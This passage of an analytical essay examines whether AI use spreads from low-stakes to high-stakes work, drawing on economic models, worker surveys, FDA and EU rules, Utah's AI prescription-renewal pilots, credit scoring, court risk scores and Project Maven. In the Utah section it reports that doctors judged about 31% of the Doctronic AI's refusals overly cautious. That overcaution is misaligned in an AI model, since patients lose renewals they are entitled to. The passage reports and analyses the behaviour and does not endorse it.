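In Aldana and colleagues' model, a farmer who tries one crop trait also revises her belief about another, by an amount that depends on how closely she thinks the two are related. If she is equally uncertain about both, the shift in the second belief is the shift in the first multiplied by *r*, the correlation between them. Similarly, if a doctor has used AI for 100 visit notes without finding a mistake, the change in her view of the same AI as a diagnostician would depend on how closely she thinks the two tasks are related.

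If the doctor began by expecting a 10% error rate on both tasks, her estimate for notes has fallen by 9.1 points, and the table shows roughly how her estimate for diagnosis should change. The last column shows how much of her uncertainty about diagnosis, measured as a variance, would remain if she used AI for an unlimited number of notes.

| Correlation between notes and diagnosis (*r*) | Expected error rate on diagnosis after 100 clean notes | Uncertainty left after unlimited notes |
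|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.3% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 19% |

The last column, 1 − *r*², is the share of the uncertainty about AI's performance on one task, measured as variance, that remains no matter how much someone uses it on the other. With a correlation of 0.3, a doctor who has used AI for every note of a thirty-year career knows hardly more about its diagnoses than one who has never used it. The doctor can learn the rest only from its diagnoses.

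There are reasons to think the correlation is above zero. The same language model may do both jobs, and an AI that misreads medical terms will do both badly. Aldana and colleagues suggest that a farmer who likes one trait may expect more of another from the same company, and a doctor may well think the same way about a supplier's products. But the two tasks fail in different ways. A note goes wrong when the AI mishears or omits something that was said, or makes up something that wasn't. A diagnosis can go wrong because nobody asked the right question or because the AI gave a rare disease too little weight, and a perfect record of note-taking is weak evidence about the risk of either error.

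Aldana and colleagues assumed the correlation rather than measuring it. It also describes the farmer's beliefs about the seeds, which can be wrong. A doctor who thinks of "the AI" as one colleague with one level of competence will move quickly from using it for notes to using it for diagnosis, whether or not the quality of the notes justifies it. The same belief can also discourage use, since a doctor who has had to correct many clumsy notes may never ask the AI about a difficult case, where it might have been useful. In the farming model, even a mildly disappointing trial can encourage further adoption because a cautious farmer values knowing what to expect, but a bad enough trial discourages it.

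### Learning how and learning whether

People also learn how to use a tool, and that skill may carry over to other tasks better than a record of reliability does. In *Stepping Stone Mobility* (1996), Jovanovic and Nyarko model how workers climb from one occupation to another. They argue that learning how to do a task explains career ladders, rather than learning facts about oneself or the job. In their model, workers start in safe occupations because mistakes there destroy less output, then take their skill to riskier ones.

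In the model, a farmer grows either apples or bananas in each of two periods. Growing apples for one period removes all uncertainty about apples and a fraction *r*² of the uncertainty about bananas, the same quantity as in the table above. If bananas are the riskier crop, no farmer switches from bananas to apples, and switching from apples to bananas is worthwhile only if enough of the skill carries over. As an invented example, suppose that beginners lose 10% of the possible output in apples and 50% in bananas, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Then no farmer switches at any price unless *r*² is above 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75.

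Jovanovic and Nyarko's model describes careers, so it applies only loosely to AI use, but one difference supports the forecast that use will spread to high-stakes tasks. Their farmer gives up a season of growing bananas to learn by growing apples, while a doctor can use AI for notes and for diagnosis in the same week, and using it for notes is worthwhile even if it teaches the doctor nothing. The skill also seems likely to transfer. A doctor who has learned to give the AI a full history, and to ask what it left out, will find both habits useful with a difficult case.

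A doctor who uses AI for notes could start using it for diagnosis because she has come to trust it, because she has learned how to work it, or because the hospital has already paid for it. An observer would see the same spread from notes to diagnosis in each case, but only trust depends on the AI having made few mistakes.

### Spillover among American workers

Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher, whose survey the first section introduced, have tested for spillover directly. They showed workers the ten most important activities in their occupation, asked which ones they did, and asked AI users which of those they regularly used AI for. Nearly 14,000 workers answered in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

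Bick and colleagues start from a simple rule. Worker *i* uses AI for task *t* if the gain in productivity, *g*<sub>*t*</sub>, is greater than the cost of adopting it, which has three parts:

$$\chi_{i,t} = \mu_t + \xi_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here μ<sub>*t*</sub> is a barrier that everyone doing the task faces, such as a ban on sharing confidential data. The term ξ<sub>*i*</sub> is the worker's own barrier, which is the same for every task, and ε<sub>*i,t*</sub> covers whatever is peculiar to that worker on that task. Experience enters through the worker's own barrier:

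$$\xi_i = \bar{\xi}_i - \theta E_i$$

The worker begins with a personal barrier to using AI, ξ̄<sub>*i*</sub>, and experience with AI, *E*<sub>*i*</sub>, lowers it at a rate θ. If θ is above zero, using AI for one task lowers the barrier to using it for all the others.

An invented example shows how this affects the order in which a lawyer starts using AI for different tasks. Her personal barrier is 4 when she starts and 1 after some months of practice. She uses AI for any task where the gain minus the task's barrier is greater than her personal barrier.

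| Task | Gain | Task's barrier | Gain minus barrier | Uses AI at first? | Uses AI with practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting minutes | 6 | 1 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting a routine letter | 5 | 2 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Searching for precedents | 10 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advising whether to settle | 8 | 9 | −1 | No | No |

She first uses AI for the minutes and for finding precedents. A missed precedent could lose a case, but AI saves so much time on the search that she uses it anyway. With practice, she starts using it for the letter too. Practice doesn't lead her to use it for the settlement advice, because the obstacle there is the task's own barrier. She would use it for that task only if the barrier fell or the gain grew. Stakes affect the order in which she takes up tasks only so far as they raise μ<sub>*t*</sub>, for instance through the risk of a lawsuit.

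To see whether people differ as the equation assumes, the researchers measured how much of the variation in AI use they could explain. Knowing only which task a worker was doing explained 11% (an adjusted *R*² of 0.11). Adding age, sex, race and education raised this to 13%, and replacing those traits with a separate effect for each person raised it to 44%. Who does the task therefore explains much more of the variation than which task it is, but this doesn't show why people differ. The cause could be experience, an employer who provides the software, a taste for gadgets, or a tendency to answer yes in surveys. The paper uses three tests to try to separate learning from the other explanations.

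The simplest comparison is between newer and longer-standing users. Among 6,565 people who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks, after allowing for occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks they did. That is about 9% of the 4.7 tasks an average worker reports. The main problem is that people who took up AI early were probably keener from the start, and keen people use it for more tasks, so some of the difference may not come from learning.

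Another test is whether workers are more likely to use AI for one task if they use it for their others. A plain comparison would have the same problem, that keen workers may use AI for everything. Bick and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, the share of other people who use AI for a worker's other tasks. This affects whether the worker uses AI for those tasks but doesn't depend on the worker's own enthusiasm. Suppose two managers both schedule staff. One also analyses data, for which many people use AI, and the other also inspects buildings, for which few do. If the first is more likely to use AI for scheduling, that suggests AI use spreads from one task to another.

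By this method, when the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI is 10 percentage points higher, the worker is 7.0 points more likely to use AI for the task in question, or 5.5 points with controls for broad occupational groups. The plain comparison gives about 6.2 points, and the researchers take the similarity as a sign that selection is modest.

People who are keen on AI may choose jobs full of tasks that suit it. The instrument would then partly reflect their enthusiasm, and it could give a similar figure to the plain comparison because both share the same bias. When Bick and colleagues addressed this by comparing people in the same detailed occupation, the estimate fell from 5.5 points to 1.3, with a standard error of 3.4, so the true effect could plausibly be zero or as large as in the main results. They call this estimate unreliable because people in the same detailed occupation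 do such similar tasks that the instrument varies little among them. They are right, but this means the data can't support the comparison that would best rule out sorting into jobs.

Even a sound estimate of spillover would not isolate the effect of learning. A firm may buy everyone an AI subscription because its staff do a lot of data analysis, and the staff may then use it for their schedules too. This counts as spillover here, but it happens because the staff have access to AI, not because they learned anything about it.

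The last test, for spillover from work to home, compared workers whose tasks commonly involve AI with those whose tasks don't. It estimated that using AI at work raises the chance of using it privately by 50 percentage points, against 37 in a plain comparison. The same sorting could explain this result, since people who enjoy AI may look for jobs that use it. But an employer's licence is less likely to explain what people do on their own devices at home, so this is the strongest evidence from the three tests that people carry over something they have learned.

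In a column summarising the paper, Bick and colleagues conclude that AI use will keep deepening as more workers become familiar with it. The tests make spillover across tasks likely, though its size is uncertain. They do not show that use spreads from low-stakes tasks to high-stakes ones, because none of them includes a rating of each task's stakes or a record of which task a worker took up first. A lawyer who first used AI for precedents and later for minutes would raise the estimates as much as one who did the reverse. In these data, the tasks that lead people to use AI are also mostly research, analysis and writing, whereas the forecast is that trust will grow from clerical chores.

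## Rules, liability and official approval

A doctor who trusts AI may not be allowed to use it for a given task, and a company with a good diagnostic tool may not be allowed to sell it. Regulators, courts and licensing boards mostly try to be strictest where mistakes do the most harm. If they succeed, high-stakes uses will arrive later than low-stakes ones, even if professionals are willing to start both at once.

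Regulators can demand evidence before anyone sells a product, courts can award damages after a patient or client is harmed, and licensing boards can end a professional's career. In the formula from the section on errors, courts and boards raise *L*, the loss to the professional. Regulators add a cost that the formula leaves out, which the maker pays before anyone uses the product.

Because that cost is mostly fixed, it matters least for tasks that come up often. As an invented example, if approval cost a company \$10 million and each use earned it \$5, the company would need two million uses to break even. A tool that reads screening mammograms could reach that number in a few years, while a tool for a rare and much milder condition might never reach it. Approval therefore favours common tasks, some of which are high-stakes.

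### Where the FDA draws its line

Some software that advises American doctors needs no FDA approval. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must work from medical information such as a patient's notes and test results. It must advise a health professional, not a patient. It must also let that professional see the basis for the advice, so that they don't have to take it on trust.

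Another law firm's summary, Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, tells investors that software is probably exempt if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and shows its reasoning. Software that interprets images, issues urgent directives or hides its logic is likely to be regulated. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software that predicts a patient's future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and blood tests can be exempt, but it becomes a regulated device if it predicts an imminent event.

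The four conditions mostly concern whether a doctor has the information and the time to check the advice, and none of them concerns the size of the possible harm. Software that helps an oncologist choose between cancer drugs may reach the clinic without review if it shows its reasons, while software that reads photographs of moles may not. In the earlier formula's terms, the FDA bases its regulation more on *d*, the share of errors that the doctor catches, than on *L*. AI can therefore enter high-stakes work early, provided that it only advises.

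On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software. Under the 2022 version, a tool that gave one recommendation instead of several risked counting as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will now use "enforcement discretion", meaning that it will choose not to enforce the rule, when only one option makes clinical sense and the tool meets the other conditions. This affects how doctors check the tool's output, because a doctor given a single recommendation can agree without choosing between alternatives. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner said the aim was to promote innovation in AI. It also reports that the agency skipped the usual public comment, which the two lawyers find odd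 for changes of this size.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating AI directly according to the stakes. Makers of AI systems for the uses it lists as high-risk must manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were meant to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and delayed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices.

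Medical device law still applies in European hospitals during the delay, but the Act's main restrictions on high-stakes AI in hiring, credit and education won't take effect for another year. The Act also largely exempts systems that reach the market before its duties begin, unless their makers later significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to sell hiring tools sooner than they otherwise would.

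### Liability and professional discipline

To win a malpractice case, a patient usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused the harm. The law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled how this test applies when the doctor relied on AI, mostly because very few people have brought such cases.

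Even so, the test gives doctors an incentive to accept an AI's advice when it matches normal practice and reject it when it doesn't, although a good AI would help most when it recommends something unusual. If a doctor follows an unusual recommendation and the patient gets worse, she has to defend a departure from normal practice. If she ignores it, gives the usual treatment and the patient gets worse, she has done what her colleagues would do.

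The same test could later encourage AI use. Once most radiologists run an AI check on every scan, a radiologist who skips it may have to justify that choice. So liability might hold back a high-stakes use for years and then speed up the last stage of its adoption, which would make early adoption figures a poor guide to later ones.

Lawyers have more experience with penalties. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm \$5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. By November 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 decisions from around the world involving such made-up material. Judges in these cases generally punish lawyers for failing to check AI's output, not for using AI. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, so a lawyer who fears a fine still has good reason to let AI do the search. The count is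 also a poor measure of worse errors, which are harder to detect than a nonexistent case. No opponent will report that a lawyer adopted a weak line of argument on an AI's advice.

### Utah's staged approval

A regulator that can't tell in advance whether an AI is safe can let it start under close supervision and relax the supervision as results come in. Utah has done this for prescriptions, and outsiders can follow each step because the state publishes its agreements.

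Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions. Its first medical agreement, set out in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. According to the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), 192 drugs are eligible, all for chronic conditions. They include psychiatric medicines and birth control, but no injections.

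A patient proves who she is, photographs her pill bottle or its label, and answers the AI's questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. It then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

In its proposal, Doctronic calls renewals "repetitive administrative tasks" but also describes an eight-part assessment that mirrors a doctor's clinical decision-making. The American College of Physicians objects that renewals are often harder than they look, since a refill request can be when someone notices that a patient is getting worse. By the definitions used here, a renewal is a judgement-heavy task that usually has an easy answer, but calling it administrative made it a natural place to start using AI.

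To make the plan legal, Utah agreed not to take action against Doctronic for practising without a licence, or to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. It did not change malpractice law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each prescription is issued under a doctor's licence, that patients can still sue, and that companies must carry insurance for the AI's errors or cover the cost themselves. This moves much of the malpractice risk from doctors to the company.

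Two more companies' agreements follow the same plan. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. Nolla Health's AI, which the state approved in autumn 2026, issues new prescriptions, but only for acne creams and gels. The table uses Healthesystems' summary of the Doctronic contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of Legion's, and the summary of Nolla's in *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

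| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the AI may do** | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start and renew acne creams and gels |
| **A doctor approves every case first** | 250 patients | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | 100 patients |
| **A doctor reviews cases afterwards** | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Next 500 patients, daily |
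| **A doctor reviews only a sample** | Monthly, until the end | Monthly, until the end | Weekly, until the end |

Accounts of how doctors review the AI's prescriptions differ. For Nolla, the state's own answers describe two doctors checking each early prescription and monthly samples at the end. For Doctronic, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the middle stage. In both full and sample reviews, the patient already has the pills when a doctor checks the case. If the AI gets 1% of 1,000 renewals wrong, a full review should find about ten errors and a 10% sample about one.

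By the rule of thumb from the last section, an AI that makes no errors in 250 renewals could still have a true error rate of 1.2%. Legion's test allows up to four disagreements in 250, so an AI whose renewals doctors would reject 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing, and one with a 2% rejection rate has a 44% chance. Those odds are reasonable for an antidepressant the patient has taken for years, but poor for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

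Spreading 250 cases over 190 drugs would also leave many drugs with one case or none. The state later changed Doctronic's terms so that each group of drugs has to reach 250 prescriptions separately. It also removed two drugs from the list of routine medicines: butalbital (a barbiturate in headache pills) and flecainide (a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms).

### What has happened in the pilots

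In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months, Fierce Healthcare reports. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They agreed with 69% of its refusals and found the rest overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, the doctors and the AI agreed on about 85. The doctors wanted more information on six or seven that the AI would have renewed, and would have renewed about nine that it refused.

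An agreement rate of 91% is well short of the 98% that Legion needs, but it's hard to say how bad that is. A second doctor who reviewed the disputed renewals usually sided with the AI, so at least one doctor approved 97% of all renewals. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If so, a high agreement rate partly reflects how alike doctors' judgments are, and an AI could reach one while making the same mistakes they do. The sample was also small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

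About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no solid evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages. Testers who deliberately attacked the system found weaknesses, but the office thinks these are unlikely to harm ordinary users.

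The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. Officials at the Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They have since set up a working group with the board.

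In August 2026, seven months after its launch, Doctronic's refill pilot was still in its first stage, with a doctor approving each case. Nolla's pilot began the next month, so Utah had agreed to let AI start treatments before any AI there had renewed a prescription by itself. This step may well be safe, since acne cream is a mild case and Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier use. But the refill pilot had not yet produced the evidence that was supposed to justify this step. Mello had warned of this, saying that approving one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone planned. The office told the medical board that it had about 40 more proposals to assess.

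The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks for more evidence before it tests a use of AI in which mistakes would be serious or difficult to reverse. Low-stakes uses therefore come first, roughly as forecast, because officials set that order. It reflects what regulators fear, and it would be the same whether or not doctors had learned to trust the AI.

It is also uncertain how much a state can permit. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The system works from photographs of patients' faces, and in its later stages it acts before any doctor looks at the case, so it seems to fail at least two of the conditions for exemption. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has not signalled any plan to intervene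 in the refill programme.

### Is diffusion slow where errors are costly?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions like these to keep AI adoption slow in high-stakes work. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they start from about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as criminal risk prediction. Most of these systems use simple, decades-old statistical methods. Few use modern methods, and none uses the architecture behind chatbots.

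In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute much of the delay in adopting AI for high-stakes tasks to safety. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will fail. They cite Epic's sepsis predictor, which looked accurate in testing but did far worse in hospitals. Developers also learn slowly when errors have serious consequences. A chess program can improve by playing itself for a few hours, but developers of self-driving cars needed over two decades because at each stage they could put only as many cars on the road as was safe. Regulation then enforces this slower pace, and they give the FDA and the EU's AI Act as examples. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly through high-stakes tasks, over decades.

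Their list is good evidence about AI that organisations install to make decisions, but much weaker evidence about a doctor who types a case into a chatbot. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that people were already using chatbots for consequential work without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor count an individual's decision to use AI as adoption, so the objection applies on their own definition. Their partial answer is that many people can use AI without using it much. They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

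Events since April 2025 have partly undercut the essay's argument, because the rules it expected to slow AI adoption have proved easy to loosen. Within 16 months of its publication, the FDA had relaxed its policy on decision support, the EU had postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, and Utah had suspended licensing rules for an AI that renews prescriptions. Rules that officials can lift in a few months limit the speed of adoption less than the difficulty of testing AI safely does.

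So far, though, they have been right about delegation. Even in the state most willing to experiment, doctors were still approving all of Doctronic's renewals in August 2026, and Nolla's AI will have handled 600 patients before only a sample of its work is checked. In the Claude conversations from the first section, too, the AI seldom worked alone on personal medical questions. Twenty months is too short to settle a prediction about decades. A good early test will be whether the pilots reach their last stages, with thousands of patients and only occasional checks, and whether other states copy them. Doctronic has been talking to Arizona and Wyoming.

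### Using AI without asking

Much of the dispute is about AI use that no institution has approved. An employee with a phone can ask a chatbot almost any work question without the FDA or the employer knowing.

Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, surveyed a representative sample of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany about both the AI use that employees start themselves and the use that employers introduce. Of these employees, 64% used AI tools but only 20% used them often. Use depended strongly on skill and much less on the workplace or the region. Where employers had introduced the tools, staff used them more often, received more training and thought they gained more from them. But official adoption did not widen access, as much the same kinds of people used AI whether or not their employer had introduced it.

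Unofficial use could involve AI in consequential decisions years before any approval, because the skilled workers who use AI most are also the most likely to have tasks that require judgement. When use is unofficial, the tool's maker doesn't have to show that it is safe for that purpose, and nobody sets a minimum number of supervised cases. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* got into trouble in much this way, by using a general chatbot that nobody had tested for legal research.

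The other reading is that unofficial use stays shallow. An employee who hides her AI use can't connect the AI to patient records, change how her department works or share her error counts with colleagues. Not sharing error counts is a serious handicap, because pooling cases is the only practical way to learn about rare errors. Fear of discipline also gives her a reason to keep quiet about the cases that went wrong. The German figures fit this reading somewhat better, but they don't prove it, because employers may introduce AI in the jobs where it is most useful and people would use it often anyway. The figures also don't separate low-stakes tasks from high-stakes ones, so the 20% could be drafting emails or deciding on loans.

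Both readings are probably right, but about different kinds of use. Unofficial use leads professionals to ask AI for advice on serious cases sooner, because they need only a device to ask. It does little to speed up delegation, which requires access that only an institution can give. A doctor can ask a chatbot on her own phone whether to renew a patient's heart drug, but she can't have it send the prescription to the pharmacy.

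## High-stakes uses that came early

Some lenders and courts, as well as the US military, used formulas or software in serious decisions long before their staff used them for much else. One case dates from the 1930s.

### Credit scoring

Until the mid-twentieth century, an American who wanted a loan usually had to convince a loan officer, who judged the applicant's income, references and character. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 to replace that judgement with a calculated score. They sold their first scorecard to a consumer finance company in 1958. It gave points for facts about the applicant, such as job and housing, and a clerk could add them up by hand.

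Credit scoring spread in the late 1960s, when banks issued credit cards in large numbers and received more applications than their officers could read. Rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which banned discrimination in lending, then helped by letting lenders use an applicant's age more freely in a statistically sound scoring system than in an officer's own assessment. Fair, Isaac launched the general-purpose FICO score in 1989, and in 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from banks, recommended it for home loans. Scoring therefore reached small loans nearly four decades before it became standard for mortgages, so lending roughly followed the order the forecast predicts.

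A typical modern scorecard is a logistic regression. If *p* is the chance that an applicant defaults, then

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

where each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as the number of recent missed payments, and each β is a weight that the lender estimates from past loans. The lender then converts the result into points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 600 means odds of 15 to 1 that the applicant will repay, and that every 20 points doubles those odds. If the lender earns \$200 on a loan that the customer repays and loses \$3,000 on one that the customer doesn't, it should lend when the odds are better than 3,000 to 200, or 15 to 1. The cut-off is therefore 600. At a score of 580 the odds are 7.5 to 1, so about 88 of every 100 applicants would have repaid, and the lender turns all of them away.

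This calculation includes only the lender's gains and losses. An applicant who is refused may lose a home or a business, but the lender loses only \$200 in profit. In the earlier dosing example, the hospital bore most of the loss, but here almost all of it falls on someone outside the institution. The lender makes thousands of these decisions and can afford to get many wrong, so a decision that is high-stakes for the applicant is a small one for the lender.

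Lenders also discover bad loans quickly, within a year or two, but they don't find out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Risk scores in court

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied about 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 favourable signs each had, such as a steady work record. Men with high counts broke parole far less often. By the mid-1930s the state employed actuaries to predict parole violations in this way for its parole board, which had previously relied on the case file and an interview.

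Bail scores followed in 1961. Judges in New York mostly based bail on the charge, and the Vera Foundation, a charity, wanted them to release more people without bail. Its staff interviewed defendants, gave them points for a job, a family and a fixed address, and recommended release for those with enough points.

The best-known tool in sentencing is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed in 1998. It turns a questionnaire and a criminal record into a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. A Wisconsin judge saw Eric Loomis's score before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a formula the company kept secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016, holding that judges may consider the score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence.

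Individual judges rarely chose these tools. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and two years later the state's courts switched to the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail, but the number of people they released rose only slightly. The change also faded as judges went back to their old habits. A state can therefore adopt a high-stakes tool years before its professionals rely on it, if they ever do. For the level test, a survey of court systems would give a much higher figure than a study of judges' decisions.

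### Maven and the war in Iran

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. The software marked vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The data company Palantir later became the main supplier.

Maven's role has since grown much larger. It now combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding.

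The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Many teams worked at once, so 86 seconds isn't how long anyone spent on each target, but nobody could have kept up the first day's pace with the older method, in which analysts spent hours on the work.

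Officially, people make the decisions with advice from Maven. Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran inside the system, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

On the first morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike. The Pentagon had still not released the review by late November.

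Several headlines went further. The French site Developpez.com headlined its account *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* ("Pentagon investigators say Palantir's AI was behind it"), though its summary lists excessive use of Maven as only one of three contributing factors. Outlook India (September 2026) reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

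These accounts can all be true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, software could process the entry correctly and still produce a terrible result. People could have made the same mistake without AI, but at a slower pace they would have had more time to look for a newer picture. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Until the review is public, the best-supported reading is that Maven contributed by making it easy to approve targets without checking them, and even that relies on accounts from anonymous officials.

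Maven also came before the Pentagon's AI for paperwork. The department did not launch a chatbot for its whole workforce until December 2025, more than eight years after Maven began. This order probably had more to do with technology than with attitudes to risk, because software could find trucks in images years before it could write memos well.

### Why these uses came early

In all three cases, there were more decisions to make than people to make them. Making many decisions also spreads the fixed cost of building a system and lets an institution measure how often it is wrong. A lender can compare thousands of scored loans with thousands that its officers approved, which no single professional could do. Errors are harder to measure in court, because no one can observe whether a defendant whom a judge jailed would have missed a hearing. They are hardest to measure in war, where an army may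 never learn what was inside a building it destroyed.

The buyer was also an institution, not the professional whose judgement the score would affect, and this may matter more than accuracy. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, and in nearly all of them simple formulas predicted human behaviour at least as well as clinicians did. Clinicians were free to decide for themselves, and most ignored the formulas. Lenders adopted similar ones because managers could order loan officers to use them.

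The people affected by these decisions usually had no say in whether risk scores were used. Patients who dislike AI, as many did in the earlier experiments, can go elsewhere, but defendants can't choose their court, and borrowers have trouble finding a lender that doesn't use scores. In a rare public vote on the question, about 56% of California voters in 2020 rejected a 2018 law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. The bail industry campaigned hard against the law, so the vote was not only about algorithms, but it suggests that risk scores might have spread more slowly if more states had held similar votes.

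Finally, institutions present the scores as advice, which leaves legal responsibility unchanged. The Wisconsin ruling and the FDA's exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for a recommendation both depend on this advisory role. But a score is an added check only if the judge forms a view before reading it.

These conditions extend the earlier point that whoever chooses to use AI weighs only their own *L*. Where an institution can pass most of the harm to people who have no say, it may adopt AI for a high-stakes task as readily as for a low-stakes one. Credit scoring fits this pattern best. Maven fits less well, because a failed strike can also lead to the deaths of an army's own soldiers, and the wish to strike quickly probably mattered more.

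### Do old formulas count as AI?

Most of the prediction tools in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute are regressions on a few hand-picked inputs, and some are simpler than they look. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which can use 137 inputs.

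If the formulas used in credit scoring and parole prediction count as AI, their history seems to refute the forecast that AI use starts with low-stakes tasks, because these high-stakes uses began between the 1930s and the 1950s. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count the formulas as AI, and they think the same fields support the forecast because courts still use methods that are decades old.

Regulators tend to define AI broadly. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, define it as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including in decision-making. In the regulators' 2024 survey, firms' AI systems included linear models. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, made up 32% of the systems, and transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, made up 10%.

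A definition of AI broad enough to include a hand-added scorecard also includes a machine that reads account numbers and updates balances. Bank of America began processing cheques by computer in 1959, a year after the first scorecard. Under this definition, low-stakes and high-stakes uses in banking began at almost the same time, so banking fails the timing test, though high-stakes uses did not clearly come first either.

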